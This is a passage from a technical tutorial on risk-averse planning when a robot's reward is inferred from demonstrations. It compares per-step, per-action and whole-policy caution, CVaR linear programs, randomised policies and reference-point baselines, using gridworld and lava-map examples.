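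Brown and colleagues recommend this weighted average and sweep it in a problem about replacing machine parts. A machine passes through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the operator either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but its cost is uncertain, with a small chance of a very large bill that grows as the machine ages. With all the weight on the mean, the best policy never replaces anything. As the weight moves towards CVaR at α = 0.01, the policy starts to replace parts some of the time. With all the weight on CVaR, it always replaces them in the oldest machines and sometimes in the two stages before that. Plotting the mean against CVaR for each weight showed that a small sacrifice in the average bought a large improvement in the worst 1%. (Computing such a policy over many steps is harder than scoring a column of samples, and the next section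 takes it up.)

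## Applying caution to a step, an action or a whole policy

A route has many steps, so after choosing a risk measure, the designers must also decide whether to apply it to the reward of each step, the value of each action or the return of the whole policy. The robot can end up taking different routes depending on this choice, even with the same posterior and risk measure. The examples below use no discounting and a deviation penalty with k = 1, except where noted.

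### Penalising the reward of each step

The simplest procedure replaces each uncertain reward with a pessimistic one and then plans as usual.

```
for each state s and action a:
    m = mean of r_i(s, a) over the N sampled rewards
    σ = standard deviation of r_i(s, a) over the N sampled rewards
    r_cautious(s, a) = m − kσ
π = optimal policy for r_cautious
```

Bajgar and colleagues used this procedure, with k = 2, in the small gridworld where the agent went around an unknown tile. It takes one pass over the samples and one planning problem, however many samples there are. The planning requires known dynamics or a simulator. The procedure uses only the mean and standard deviation of each reward from the posterior, so it works even with AVRIL, which gives no correlations between rewards.

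Ignoring correlations makes the penalty too large when errors can cancel. Suppose a path crosses four cells whose rewards have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1. The step penalties add up to 4, but the total reward has a variance of 4 and so a standard deviation of 2. If the path has a mean total reward of 10 and another route is worth 7 for certain, step penalties give the path a score of 6 and the robot takes the other route. A penalty on the total would give the path a score of 8, and the robot would take it. With 100 such cells, the step penalties would add up to 100, while the standard deviation of the total would be 10.

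If all four cells contain the same uncertain terrain, their errors are identical, so the total has a standard deviation of 4 and the step penalties are exactly right. The same is true for a robot that crosses one uncertain cell four times.

The standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations. A policy's value under the penalised rewards is therefore a lower bound on the mean minus k standard deviations of its return. CVaR gives the same kind of bound, because it never penalises combining separate risks. VaR does not, as the two independent shortcuts in the previous section showed. (The next section returns to the difference between per-step and per-path caution for worst cases.)

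Step penalties can even reject an action that is better under every hypothesis. The background section described two reward functions that no demonstration in the same environment can distinguish. Under one, entering the grass earns −2 and driving on to the goal earns 10. Under the other, they earn −6.5 and 15. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving straight is worth 7.0 under both, compared with 6.2 for taking the track.

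If the two reward hypotheses are equally likely, the standard deviations are 2.25 for entering the grass and 2.5 for driving on. The step penalties lower the rewards to −6.5 and 10, a combination neither hypothesis contains. Driving straight then scores −6.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 2.5, and the robot takes the track. More demonstrations of the same kind would not remove this penalty, because they cannot reduce the uncertainty that causes it.

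### Penalising the value of each action

ValueWalk and QVIRL already provide a posterior over optimal action values, so the designers may want to apply the risk measure to it directly.

```
for each sampled reward r_i:
    Q_i = optimal action values for r_i     (skip if the posterior is already over Q*)
in the current state s, for each action a:
    score(a) = mean of Q_i(s, a) − k × standard deviation of Q_i(s, a)
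take the action with the highest score
```

QVIRL scores an action with one evaluation of the network and needs no model of the dynamics. Methods that sample only rewards, such as Bayesian REX, require solving one planning problem per sample before they can score an action.

This procedure accounts for correlations along a route, because each Q_i adds up rewards from a single sample. The path over four independent cells gets a penalty of 2, and driving straight through the grass gets none, since it is worth 7.0 under both rewards. But each Q_i also assumes that the robot will follow the best policy for that sample, which can hide a risk completely.

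Suppose the robot can collect a sure reward of 3 or enter a fork with two exits. Two hypotheses about the exits are equally likely:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Go left | 10 | −10 |
| Go right | −10 | 10 |
| Q* for entering the fork | 10 | 10 |
| Sure reward | 3 | 3 |

Under each hypothesis, the optimal policy enters the fork and takes the good exit, so entering has Q* = 10 in every sample. The mean, the CVaR and the worst case are therefore all 10, and no value of k or α would make the robot avoid the fork. But once inside, the robot cannot tell which exit is good. Going left, going right and tossing a coin each average 0 over the posterior, which is worse than the sure 3.

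As the earlier discussion of learning showed, averaging Q* over a posterior can overstate what a robot will get. A risk measure does not correct this error at the fork, because its inputs show no risk. A posterior over Q* describes an agent that will learn the true reward before its next choice. This would be right if someone who knew the answer were waiting at the fork. If that person were right only with probability q, entering would be worth 10(2q − 1) on average, which is more than 3 only if q is above 0.65.

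Step penalties avoid this trap because they produce a single plan for a single reward function. Each exit has a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so entering scores −10 and the robot takes the guaranteed 3 instead.

Designers can fix this at the level of actions by evaluating one fixed policy π under every sampled reward, using Qπ in place of Q*. If π goes left inside the fork, the value of entering is 10 in one sample and −10 in the other, so the risk is visible again. The computation is short because designers work out the policy's occupancies only once, and its return under each sampled reward is then a sum of rewards weighted by those occupancies.

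Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, build this requirement into their model. One of their problems is restocking relief supplies during a war or famine, where each scenario can come from a different forecast of supply and demand. The planner has to choose one policy before knowing which scenario is true, and follow it in all of them. They also solve each scenario separately, but only to get an optimistic bound on what a single policy could achieve. At the fork, this bound is 10, but a single policy can guarantee at most 3.

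The designers could collect the optimal policy for each sample and score each one under all the samples. This works only if the collected policies include a good compromise. They would not include taking the sure 3, because it is not optimal under either hypothesis. To find such compromises reliably, the designers have to search over all policies.

### Measuring risk on the return of a whole policy

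The off-road map, with 62,500 cells and eight directions of travel, has 8⁶²⁵⁰⁰ policies that assign one action to each cell, so nobody could list them. The search becomes manageable when its unknowns are occupancies instead of action probabilities. A set of non-negative numbers d(s, a) is the occupancy of some policy exactly when it satisfies a flow equation for every state s:

Σ d(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

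The sum on the left runs over actions a, the sum on the right runs over all states s′ and actions a′, and p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s. The equation sets the visits to a state equal to the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from all states.

In the example of the grass and the gravel track, driving straight has an occupancy of 1 for entering the grass and 0.9 for driving on. Its return is 1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 10 = 7.0, as before. The general procedure is:

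```
find occupancies d(s, a) ≥ 0 that satisfy the flow equations
and maximise the risk measure of J_1, …, J_N,
    where J_i = Σ d(s, a) r_i(s, a)
π(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, a′)
```

The designers need to know the dynamics and have samples of the complete reward function, so that rewards from the same sample stay together. Each Jᵢ and the flow equations are linear in d, so the difficulty of the problem depends on the risk measure.

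**Gaussian rewards.** If the posterior over rewards is Gaussian, with mean r̄ and covariance matrix Σ, the return of every policy is Gaussian too. Its mean is dᵀr̄ and its variance is dᵀΣd, where d is the list of all occupancies. The return that a policy reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − ε is

dᵀr̄ − k√(dᵀΣd)

where k depends only on ε and is 1.64 for a probability of 95%. The square root is the length of the vector Σ^½d. Maximising a linear function minus such a length, subject to linear constraints, is a second-order cone program, for which standard solvers find the global maximum efficiently.

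This result comes from Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010). Ruan, Chen and Ho write out the full program in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) and caution that it needs the exact distribution as input and fails for general distributions. The program suits QVIRL, whose implied posterior over rewards is Gaussian, but it has the same difficulty with skewed tails as QVIRL. The covariance matrix is also too big to store for a large map, unless the reward depends on a modest number of features.

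**Quantiles of other distributions.** The quantile problem is NP-hard for general reward distributions, so no efficient method is known for every case. The difficulty is in choosing which samples to ignore. With ten equally likely samples and a required probability of 90%, a policy may do arbitrarily badly in one of them. A planner can drop each sample in turn, maximise the lowest return among the other nine and keep the best of the ten answers. With 2,000 samples and a required probability of 95%, there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose the 100 samples to drop.

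Meraklı and Küçükyavuz instead give the solver a yes-or-no variable for each scenario, which produces a mixed-integer program that can still take very long to solve. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes another approach for uncertain dynamics, which is to plan for the worst case in a set of possible models. This is tractable if the set is defined separately for each state and action. Like the step penalties, it ignores the chance that errors in different places cancel out.

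Ruan and colleagues still prefer quantiles to CVaR when samples are scarce. They simulated a choice between two actions with heavy-tailed rewards, one better by a fixed amount, and estimated both measures from 1,000 samples per action. Choosing by the estimated quantile picked the better action more often than choosing by the estimated CVaR, and the difference grew as the tails became heavier. This is a fair point about estimation, but a quantile still ignores how bad the samples below it are.

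**The mean and CVaR.** Brown and colleagues showed that a weighted average of the mean and CVaR leads to a linear program, which they call BROIL. It uses the formula for CVaR with a threshold c and adds one variable zᵢ for the shortfall in each sample. With pᵢ for the probability of sample i and w for the weight on the mean, the program is to maximise

w Σ pᵢJᵢ + (1 − w)(c − Σ pᵢzᵢ/α)

subject to zᵢ ≥ c − Jᵢ, zᵢ ≥ 0 and the flow equations. The solver pushes each zᵢ down to the larger of 0 and c − Jᵢ, because shortfalls reduce the objective. Every term is linear in the unknowns d, c and z, so solvers can find the best policy in polynomial time. Other convex measures, such as entropic risk, give a convex program that is still tractable.

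In the original fork example, let s be the probability that the robot takes the sure 3, and let ℓ and ρ be the probabilities that it enters and goes left or right, respectively. The returns under the two hypotheses are 3s + 10(ℓ − ρ) and 3s − 10(ℓ − ρ). With α = 0.5 and no weight on the mean, the program maximizes the lower of the two, 3s − 10|ℓ − ρ|. The maximum is at s = 1, so the robot takes the sure reward.

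On a grid with 3,600 states, Brown and colleagues solved the program in an average of 119 seconds on a laptop, given the reward samples. They cite a solution time of about two hours for a CVaR method on a grid of similar size where the reward was known and the risk came from chance. Reward uncertainty is easier to handle because the occupancies determine the return under every sample. As long as the robot receives no new evidence about the reward, it gains nothing from remembering how it reached its current state. When the risk comes from chance, the best action can depend on how much reward the robot has already collected.

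The solver picks the policy whose sampled tail looks best, so the CVaR it reports tends to be too high, especially when the tail contains only a few samples. Designers can correct for this by scoring the finished policy on new samples. Brown and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee safety, since it protects the robot only against the uncertainty in its posterior.

### Why the best policy may toss a coin

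Brown and colleagues tested the linear program on the machine-replacement problem from the previous section. The test used no demonstrations, only a prior in which the cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution and the cost of replacing parts follows a normal distribution. Even the most cautious policy mixed the two actions in the second and third stages of ageing.

An ordinary decision problem with known rewards never requires a randomized policy. Its return is linear in the occupancies, so some corner of the set of possible occupancies is optimal, and every corner corresponds to a policy that takes one action in each state. CVaR is not linear in the occupancies, so its maximum can lie between the corners, where the policy randomizes between actions.

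We can see this at the fork by lowering the sure reward from 3 to −1. A policy that always goes left earns −10 under one of the hypotheses, so a cautious robot that must commit to one action takes the −1. Entering and tossing a fair coin is better, since it earns an average of 0 under both hypotheses, and the linear program finds this policy. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz give a similar example with a single state and two actions, each with a cost of 0 in one scenario and 2 in the other. Always choosing the same action risks a cost of 2 per step, while choosing each action half the time gives an average cost of 1 in both scenarios.

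On a single run, tossing the coin is as risky as always going left. Averaged over the hypotheses, either policy ends with 10 half the time and −10 half the time. The coin reduces risk only when the robot repeats the trip. Over 100 trips, always going left brings a total of either 1,000 or −1,000, while tossing the coin each time brings a total near 0, with a standard deviation of 100.

The measure of risk depends only on the average return under each hypothesis, and that average is taken over the coin's outcomes as well. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz recommend this kind of model for totals over many instances, such as the cost of stocking many types of supplies. It also suits the replacement problem, where the factory has many machines. Replacing parts with probability 0.3 then amounts to replacing them in 30% of the machines, and the total cost will be close to its average.

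For a robot that makes one trip, the designers should restrict the search to policies that take a single action in each state. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz mention other reasons for this restriction, including ethical objections to random decisions in health care and disaster relief. The restriction brings yes-or-no variables back into the program, which then takes longer to solve. Rounding a randomised policy to its most probable actions is quicker but can produce a bad policy. At the modified fork, rounding would replace the coin toss with a fixed exit and expose the robot to −10, even though the best policy without a coin toss takes the −1.

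### Continuous problems and unknown dynamics

The linear program needs a list of states and their transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, keeps the same objective but improves a parameterised policy, such as a neural network, in small steps:

```
repeat:
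    run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories
    for each sampled reward r_i:
        v_i = average total of r_i over the batch
    c = the v_i for which c − Σ p_i max(0, c − v_i)/α is largest
    for each sampled reward r_i:
        weight_i = p_i × w
        if v_i ≤ c: add p_i × (1 − w)/α to weight_i
    take one policy-gradient step using the reward Σ weight_i r_i
```

Each step is ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted average of the sampled rewards, giving extra weight to the rewards under which the current policy does worst. With ten equally likely samples, α = 0.2 and w = 0.5, the two worst samples get a weight of 0.3 each and the other eight get 0.05 each. The weights change as the policy changes. At the modified fork, a policy that goes left too often does badly under hypothesis 2, so hypothesis 2 gets more weight, which moves the policy back towards the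 right.

Scoring each trajectory under N rewards takes more computation than usual but requires no extra trajectories, and Javed and colleagues point out that collecting data is often the bottleneck in reinforcement learning. They report that the method outperformed other imitation-learning algorithms when the demonstrations were ambiguous. Its main drawbacks are that gradient steps may stop at a local optimum and that the training trajectories come from a policy that is not yet cautious. Designers of a real vehicle would therefore want to train the policy in a simulator.

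If neither version is practical, step penalties are a reasonable fallback because they usually err towards too much caution. Penalties on Q* suit the last choice in a run, when there is no later decision to be optimistic about, and settings where the robot will learn the true reward before it has to choose again.

### Why replanning can undo a cautious plan

Robots often recompute their plans as they go. When a robot maximizes mean reward, the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from any state along the way, so replanning causes no problems. The rest of a plan that maximizes CVaR may no longer be optimal partway through, even if the robot has learned nothing new.

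Suppose a robot has to collect rocks first. Afterwards it can either collect plants or inspect a charging station. Its operator cares about rocks or about plants, with equal probability, and the robot gets no feedback on which:

| | Operator wants rocks | Operator wants plants |
|---|---|---|
| Rocks | 10 | 0 |
| Plants | 0 | 8 |
| Charging station | 3 | 3 |

At the start, rocks followed by plants are worth 10 or 8 in total, and rocks followed by the charging station are worth 13 or 3. With α = 0.5, CVaR is the lower of the two totals, so the robot plans to collect plants. The plants are a hedge because they are valuable exactly when the rocks are not.

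Once the robot has the rocks, it replans using only the rewards still to come. Plants are worth 0 or 8, and the charging station is worth 3 either way, so the robot goes to the station because its worst case is better. Its total over the whole run is 13 or 3, which is worse than the original plan's total both on average (8 instead of 9) and in the worst case (3 instead of 8).

The simplest fix is to follow the original plan unless new evidence arrives. If the robot has to replan, it can keep a running total of past reward under each sample and add it to the future returns before applying the risk measure. Here the running totals are 10 and 0. Adding them gives 10 or 8 for the plants and 13 or 3 for the station, so the robot continues to the plants.

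*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem for chance risk with a known reward. In that setting, the CVaR of the total return has no Bellman equation over the ordinary states, and the best policy generally depends on the robot's history. A standard solution is to extend the state with a running total of the reward collected so far. One total is enough because there is only one reward function, but a robot that replans with N sampled reward functions needs N totals.

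A different approach applies the risk measure at every step, to the distribution of values one step ahead. Plans made this way stay consistent, but the resulting score is no longer the CVaR of the total return. Muni and colleagues note that this score is harder to interpret and often leads to overly conservative behaviour.

### What whole-policy caution achieved on 100 gridworlds

The earlier comparison by Bajgar and colleagues on 100 random grids also tests whole-policy caution, because each cautious policy maximised the CVaR of its return under one method's posterior. The table shows each policy's average over the reference posterior next to the worst-10% scores given earlier, on the same scale.

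| Posterior used for planning | Posterior mean, mean reward | Posterior mean, cautious | Worst 10%, mean reward | Worst 10%, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 112.1 | 107.7 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL | 106.4 | 89.6 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | 5.4 | 27.1 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk's posterior, caution raised the worst-10% return by 2.2 points and lowered the average by 4.4. The standard errors are between 2 and 3 points, so the gain could be noise. If the optimisation succeeded, no other policy would have had a higher worst-10% return, because ValueWalk's cautious policy maximised that return on the same posterior that Bajgar and colleagues used for the evaluation.

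The prior may explain why there was so little to gain. It gave every state a mean reward of −1, so even a risk-neutral policy tends to avoid unfamiliar states that have no other benefit. The policy that was optimal for the true reward did not avoid such states, and it averaged only 64.0 over the posterior and −4.1 in the worst 10%.

With QVIRL's posterior, caution wasn't worth the lost return, because the gain in the worst 10% was small and well within the standard errors of 3.9 and 2.8. The cautious policy avoided outcomes that were bad under QVIRL's approximate tail but mostly not under the reference posterior. Designers who see such a result on a small version of their task should plan for the mean reward or give it more weight.

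Bajgar and colleagues write that optimising CVaR lowered the mean return for all methods, but in the AVRIL rows it raised the mean return from 5.4 to 27.1 and the worst-10% return by about 100 points. A planner has to give up average return to improve the tail only if its average is already the best possible, and AVRIL's mean reward was too inaccurate for that. Optimising that mean probably led the policy to states whose rewards AVRIL had overestimated.

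AVRIL's lack of correlations between the reward errors in different states may have helped here. A planner that treats these errors as independent can reduce the apparent risk by spreading its visits over many states, which also makes it depend less on any one mistaken reward.

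## Choosing the reference point for gains and losses

The cautious rules described so far use the values in the table of samples without adjusting them. Each value depends on the zero point of its sampled reward, and demonstrations provide little evidence about where that zero is. Moving the zero doesn't affect which action a risk-neutral agent chooses, but it may change a cautious agent's choice, so the designers of a cautious agent have to choose a reference point for gains and losses.

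### Why the zero matters to a cautious agent

Demonstrations give evidence about the differences between action values in a state but not about their common level. They can show that one action is worth 2 more than another, but not whether the two are worth 3 and 1 or −97 and −99. The level in each posterior sample therefore comes largely from the prior.

Potential shaping, the source of this ambiguity, raises the return of every policy by Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Even if this shift differs from sample to sample, it raises every policy's average return by the same amount. The ranking by average therefore stays the same, but the ranking by worst case can change because the shift can make a different sample the worst one.

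Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Action A is worth 6 under the first and −1 under the second, while action B is worth 2 and 1. The table shows what happens when the robot measures values from different reference points and picks the action with the better worst case.

| Reference point | A | B | Worst case of A | Worst case of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero as given | 6, −1 | 2, 1 | −1 | 1 | B |
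| Value of A | 0, 0 | −4, 2 | 0 | −4 | A |
| Value of B | 4, −2 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 | B |
| Best action in hindsight | 0, −2 | −4, 0 | −2 | −4 | A |

A's average exceeds B's by 1 in every row, so a risk-neutral robot always takes A. The last row shows regret, the shortfall from the best action under each hypothesis. A can fall short by at most 2 and B by at most 4, so a robot that minimises its largest regret also takes A.

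An arbitrary shift can also reverse the choice. If both actions were worth 10 more under the second hypothesis, A would be worth 6 under the first hypothesis and 9 under the second, B would be worth 2 and 11, and the worst case would favour A. If both were worth 10 less, the worst case would depend only on the second hypothesis. A sample whose values are low overall can therefore determine a cautious choice even when the demonstrations fit every other sample equally well.

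The second and third rows illustrate a more general point from the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al.). If one of two actions has value zero in every sample, a worst-case planner takes it unless the other action is better in every sample, so the reference point acts as the default.

If the robot may randomise, it can reduce its largest regret further by taking A with probability 2/3, which gives an expected regret of 4/3 under both hypotheses. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same pattern for choosing between a treatment and no treatment when data leave the effect uncertain. The best rule is deterministic if the sign of the effect is certain and randomised otherwise. As with the coin toss at the fork, randomising helps on average over many decisions, so it offers little protection to a robot that chooses once.

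### Which baseline to choose

To remove the arbitrary level, the designers can subtract the return of a baseline under the same sampled reward:

gainᵢ(π) = Jᵢ(π) − bᵢ

Here Jᵢ(π) is the return of policy π under sample i, and bᵢ is the baseline's return under the same sample. Adding the same amount to both returns leaves the gain unchanged. The designers then apply a risk measure to the gains instead of the returns. With a Gaussian posterior such as QVIRL's, a deviation penalty on the difference between two action values requires their covariance.

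If the robot can stop without doing harm, stopping is a good baseline. The robot then acts only when it is confident that acting is better than waiting. The designers must know what waiting is worth. If waiting were worth 5 under the first hypothesis and −3 under the second, A would be better than waiting under both, and a robot that treated waiting as worth 0 would wrongly reject A. Stopping is a poor baseline for a car on a motorway, where a stationary car is a hazard.

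When a robot takes over a job from a competent human demonstrator, the natural baseline is the demonstrator's policy, which then has a gain of 0 in every sample. If the robot can reproduce that policy and maximises the CVaR of the gain, it will do at least as well as the demonstrator on average over the worst share α of its gains, to the extent that the posterior is right.

Using the demonstrator's policy as the baseline gives no protection against harms that this policy shares. Suppose the demonstrator's action is worth 6 under one hypothesis and −100 under another, while an alternative is worth 5 and 1, respectively. Relative to the demonstrator, the alternative gains −1 or 101. A worst-case planner would keep the demonstrator's action to avoid losing 1, even though switching could gain 101. A larger α, or some weight on the mean, prevents this.

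If the designers have no good default, they can use the best policy in hindsight as the reference point. In the last example, the maximum regret is 101 for the demonstrator's action and 1 for the alternative, so minimising maximum regret selects the alternative. With N sampled rewards, known dynamics and randomised policies, this minimisation is a linear program. The designers find the best return Jᵢ* for each sample, then choose the policy π that minimises δ subject to Jᵢ* − Jᵢ(π) ≤ δ for every i.

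Regret has its own drawback, because options the robot doesn't take can affect its choice. If we add an action C worth −10 or 5 to the earlier choice between A and B, the best values in hindsight become 6 and 5. The largest regrets are then 6 for A, 4 for B and 16 for C, so the robot switches from A to B, although nothing about A or B has changed. The designers should therefore leave out policies that the robot must never follow.

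None of these baselines normalizes the scale of each hypothesis's values. If the second hypothesis's values for A and B were three times as large, A's largest regret would be 6 and B's would still be 4, so minimizing the largest regret would again select B.

### Inverse reward design and the lava maps

Much of this discussion goes back to *Inverse Reward Design*, in which a robot meets lava that its designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the reward of a route as w·φ, where φ counts features such as cells of each terrain and w contains their weights. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training map:

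P(written reward | intended weights w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes a robot takes in training when it follows the written reward, and β measures how reliable the designer is. If those routes cross eight cells of dirt, one of grass and none of lava, changing the weight on lava from −100 to 100 doesn't change w·φ̃. No other written reward could have led the robot into lava on that map either. The posterior for the lava weight is therefore the same as the prior.

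The constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is hard to compute because it requires planning with every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The other plans in the training map with the written reward, treats the resulting behaviour as β demonstrations, and runs inverse reinforcement learning on them.

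They proved that adding a constant to the training features does not change the posterior. But the robot plans for the worst of the sampled weights, and its choice of route can depend on that constant. They therefore compared three baselines in a preliminary test:

- the features of the initial state, so that a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is;
- the average features from training, so that the robot tries to reproduce the behaviour that the written reward produced there;
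- the logarithm of the sum of exp(w·φ) over all possible routes, a smoothed maximum that resembles the best return in hindsight.

The training features worked best as the reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the test maps being similar to the training maps, so that the robot could usually find a route like those in training despite the lava. They expect the right reference point to depend on the situation.

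The same test compared two ways of taking the worst case. The per-path version scores a route by its total under the single worst sample. The per-step version takes the worst sample for each cell separately and adds up the results. It is more conservative, because it can combine the worst parts of different samples, but it was substantially more robust in the test.

For example, suppose a short route crosses one cell of lava and four of dirt, and a detour crosses eight cells of dirt. Sample 1 assigns −10 to lava and 3 to dirt, and sample 2 assigns 0 to lava and −1 to dirt.

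| Route | Total, sample 1 | Total, sample 2 | Per-path worst case | Per-step worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through lava | 2 | −4 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | 24 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The per-path planner crosses the lava because the only sample that makes lava bad also makes dirt good. A third sample with −10 for lava and −1 for dirt would lower the lava route's worst case to −14, and the planner would take the detour. The per-step planner chooses the detour even without the third sample, because it can use the bad value for each terrain from a different sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their result. If they are right, the per-step planner's advantage should shrink with a larger and better set of samples. Minimising the largest regret over the two samples would also select the detour, since its largest regret is at most 4, compared with 22 for the lava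 route.

In the main experiment, Lavaland, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. In the simplest condition, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, and lacked only a trustworthy weight for the lava indicator.

In another condition, the robot had two sensors whose readings agreed throughout training. In the test maps, lava had the same reading as a target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. Rewards based on either sensor were equally plausible, because the training behaviour gave no evidence of which one the designer cared about. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for the lava as if it were the target. The worst-case planner went to a target that had the correct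 reading on both sensors.

The harder conditions removed the lava indicator. Each cell instead produced 50 noisy measurements that depended on its terrain. The designer's intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, the designer fitted a linear reward to the raw measurements from 1,000 examples of these three terrains. The cautious robot avoided lava about as well as it had with the indicators, because rewards that happened to penalise lava's measurements fitted the training behaviour as well as the designer's reward did.

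In the other version, a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, and all methods did worse. The classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target. The inference also became harder, because a linear reward now had to match behaviour planned on terrain the classifier had already sorted. Caution about the reward can't fully compensate for a perception system that discards the difference between lava and a target.

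The baseline also helps explain why this robot would avoid the pot of gold mentioned earlier. The training features include neither lava nor gold, so the samples contain both positive and negative weights for each, and the worst case uses a negative one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tested such questions in simulation. For each map in a batch, the question was which of several reward functions produced the best behaviour. When Liampas introduced new features with every batch, the system needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance. While the reward was still uncertain, the cautious planners gave up much of the available reward, and some stayed near their starting point. A program that knew the true reward answered the questions, so the experiment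 does not show how well people could answer them.

### A demonstration that leaves the red cells unexplained

Brown and colleagues compared absolute and relative returns using BROIL, their linear program for balancing the mean and CVaR. Their gridworld has white cells and red cells, both with unknown costs, and an exit in the bottom right corner. A single demonstration reaches the exit through white cells only. This suggests that red is worse than white, but it doesn't show by how much, or what to do in the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crosses red.

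Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and set α to 0.05. With all the weight on CVaR, the policy based on absolute returns took a shortcut through a red cell, while the policy based on gains relative to the demonstrator avoided red entirely. As they moved the weight towards the mean, the relative version also became more likely to take the shortcut, since a baseline doesn't affect a risk-neutral policy.

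The two versions differ because they treat different samples as the bad ones. Suppose the shortcut crosses one red cell and two white ones, while the way round crosses five white cells, as did the demonstrator. Consider two sampled rewards, without discounting:

| | White −0.6, red −0.8 | White −0.1, red −1.0 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, absolute | −2.0 | −1.2 | −2.0 |
| Way round, absolute | −3.0 | −0.5 | −3.0 |
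| Shortcut, relative to demonstrator | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Way round, relative to demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When returns are measured in absolute terms, the bad case is that every cell carries a high penalty, and a short trip protects best against it. Subtracting the demonstrator's return removes these penalties because the demonstrator would also have incurred them. The remaining risk is that red is much worse than white, so the safest policy is to avoid red.

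The subtraction works well only if the demonstrator's trip is comparable to the robot's. If the demonstration had crossed three white cells, the relative worst case would be −0.9 for the shortcut and −1.2 for the way round, and the robot would take the shortcut again. Brown and colleagues use the average feature counts of the recorded trajectories as the baseline, so designers who copy this should collect demonstrations that are similar to the robot's trips in starting point and length.

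Using a baseline did not guarantee good behaviour. Brown and colleagues also ran an older method, LPAL, which compares the robot with the demonstrator under the worst possible reward, however badly that reward fits the demonstration. LPAL's policy avoided red, but aiming to match the demonstrator's feature counts exactly made it highly random, and it did not always leave the grid quickly. Both versions of BROIL did better across the posterior.

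Brown and colleagues built this grid to illustrate the difference and did not assume a true reward, so the test doesn't show which route is right. If crossing a white cell uses real fuel that might run out, the designers should care about the absolute total. If the main concern is doing something harmful that the demonstrator deliberately avoided, the relative version is the better choice, though the resulting policy will sometimes avoid harmless red cells.

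### Regret in earlier and later work

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applied regret to uncertain rewards before either study. Its method starts with an upper and a lower bound on each reward and computes the policy whose largest regret is smallest. If that regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ under any rewards within the bounds. The method then asks the user whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its range. The most effective strategy asked about rewards that were both very uncertain and important to the current policy or to the policy that could beat it by the most.

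On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this procedure reduced the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. About two thirds of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the ranges, remained, but it no longer affected which policy was best. Policies chosen by regret also came much closer to the best return under the true reward than those chosen by worst-case value.

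The main difficulty is computation, because finding the policy that minimises the maximum regret is NP-hard when the possible rewards fill a continuous region. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, speed up one part of the task, listing every policy that is best for some reward in the region. Their algorithm divides the region into cells, each with its own best policy, and moves between neighbouring cells. Representing the posterior by a finite number of samples avoids this search, but the bound on regret then holds only for the sampled rewards.

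*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers operators who learn which model is true just before a run but can prepare only a few policies in advance. The candidate models may differ in dynamics as well as rewards, and the policies must be deterministic. This problem is NP-hard even for a single policy. On a taxi task, the paper's exact algorithm found a single policy with a largest regret of 12.5, compared with 35.4 for planning with the average model. On a small maintenance task where only the costs were uncertain, the difference was proportionally much smaller, at 555 compared with 580.

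Preparing a second policy reduced regret more than any later addition, and on two of the benchmarks it eliminated regret. For example, if the robot has both A and B ready and is told the right hypothesis before it acts, it takes the better one and has no regret. Designers who can ask one question before each run may gain more from preparing two policies than from searching for a better compromise.

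Regret can also be a learning target. In their 2025 work on requesting demonstrations, Bajgar and colleagues look for a policy whose return is within ε of the best with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, which is a quantile criterion applied to regret. Once the learner has determined that one action is worse than another, it may no longer need to learn how much worse.

The cautious policies in the comparison on 100 gridworlds, by contrast, maximised the CVaR of absolute return. Even the random policy, which Bajgar and colleagues used as the zero of their scale, averaged −17.1 in its worst 10% of samples. Some of the low scores may therefore come from rewards under which most policies do badly, and a test based on regret could give a different estimate of how much caution helped.

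### Baselines for written rewards and language models

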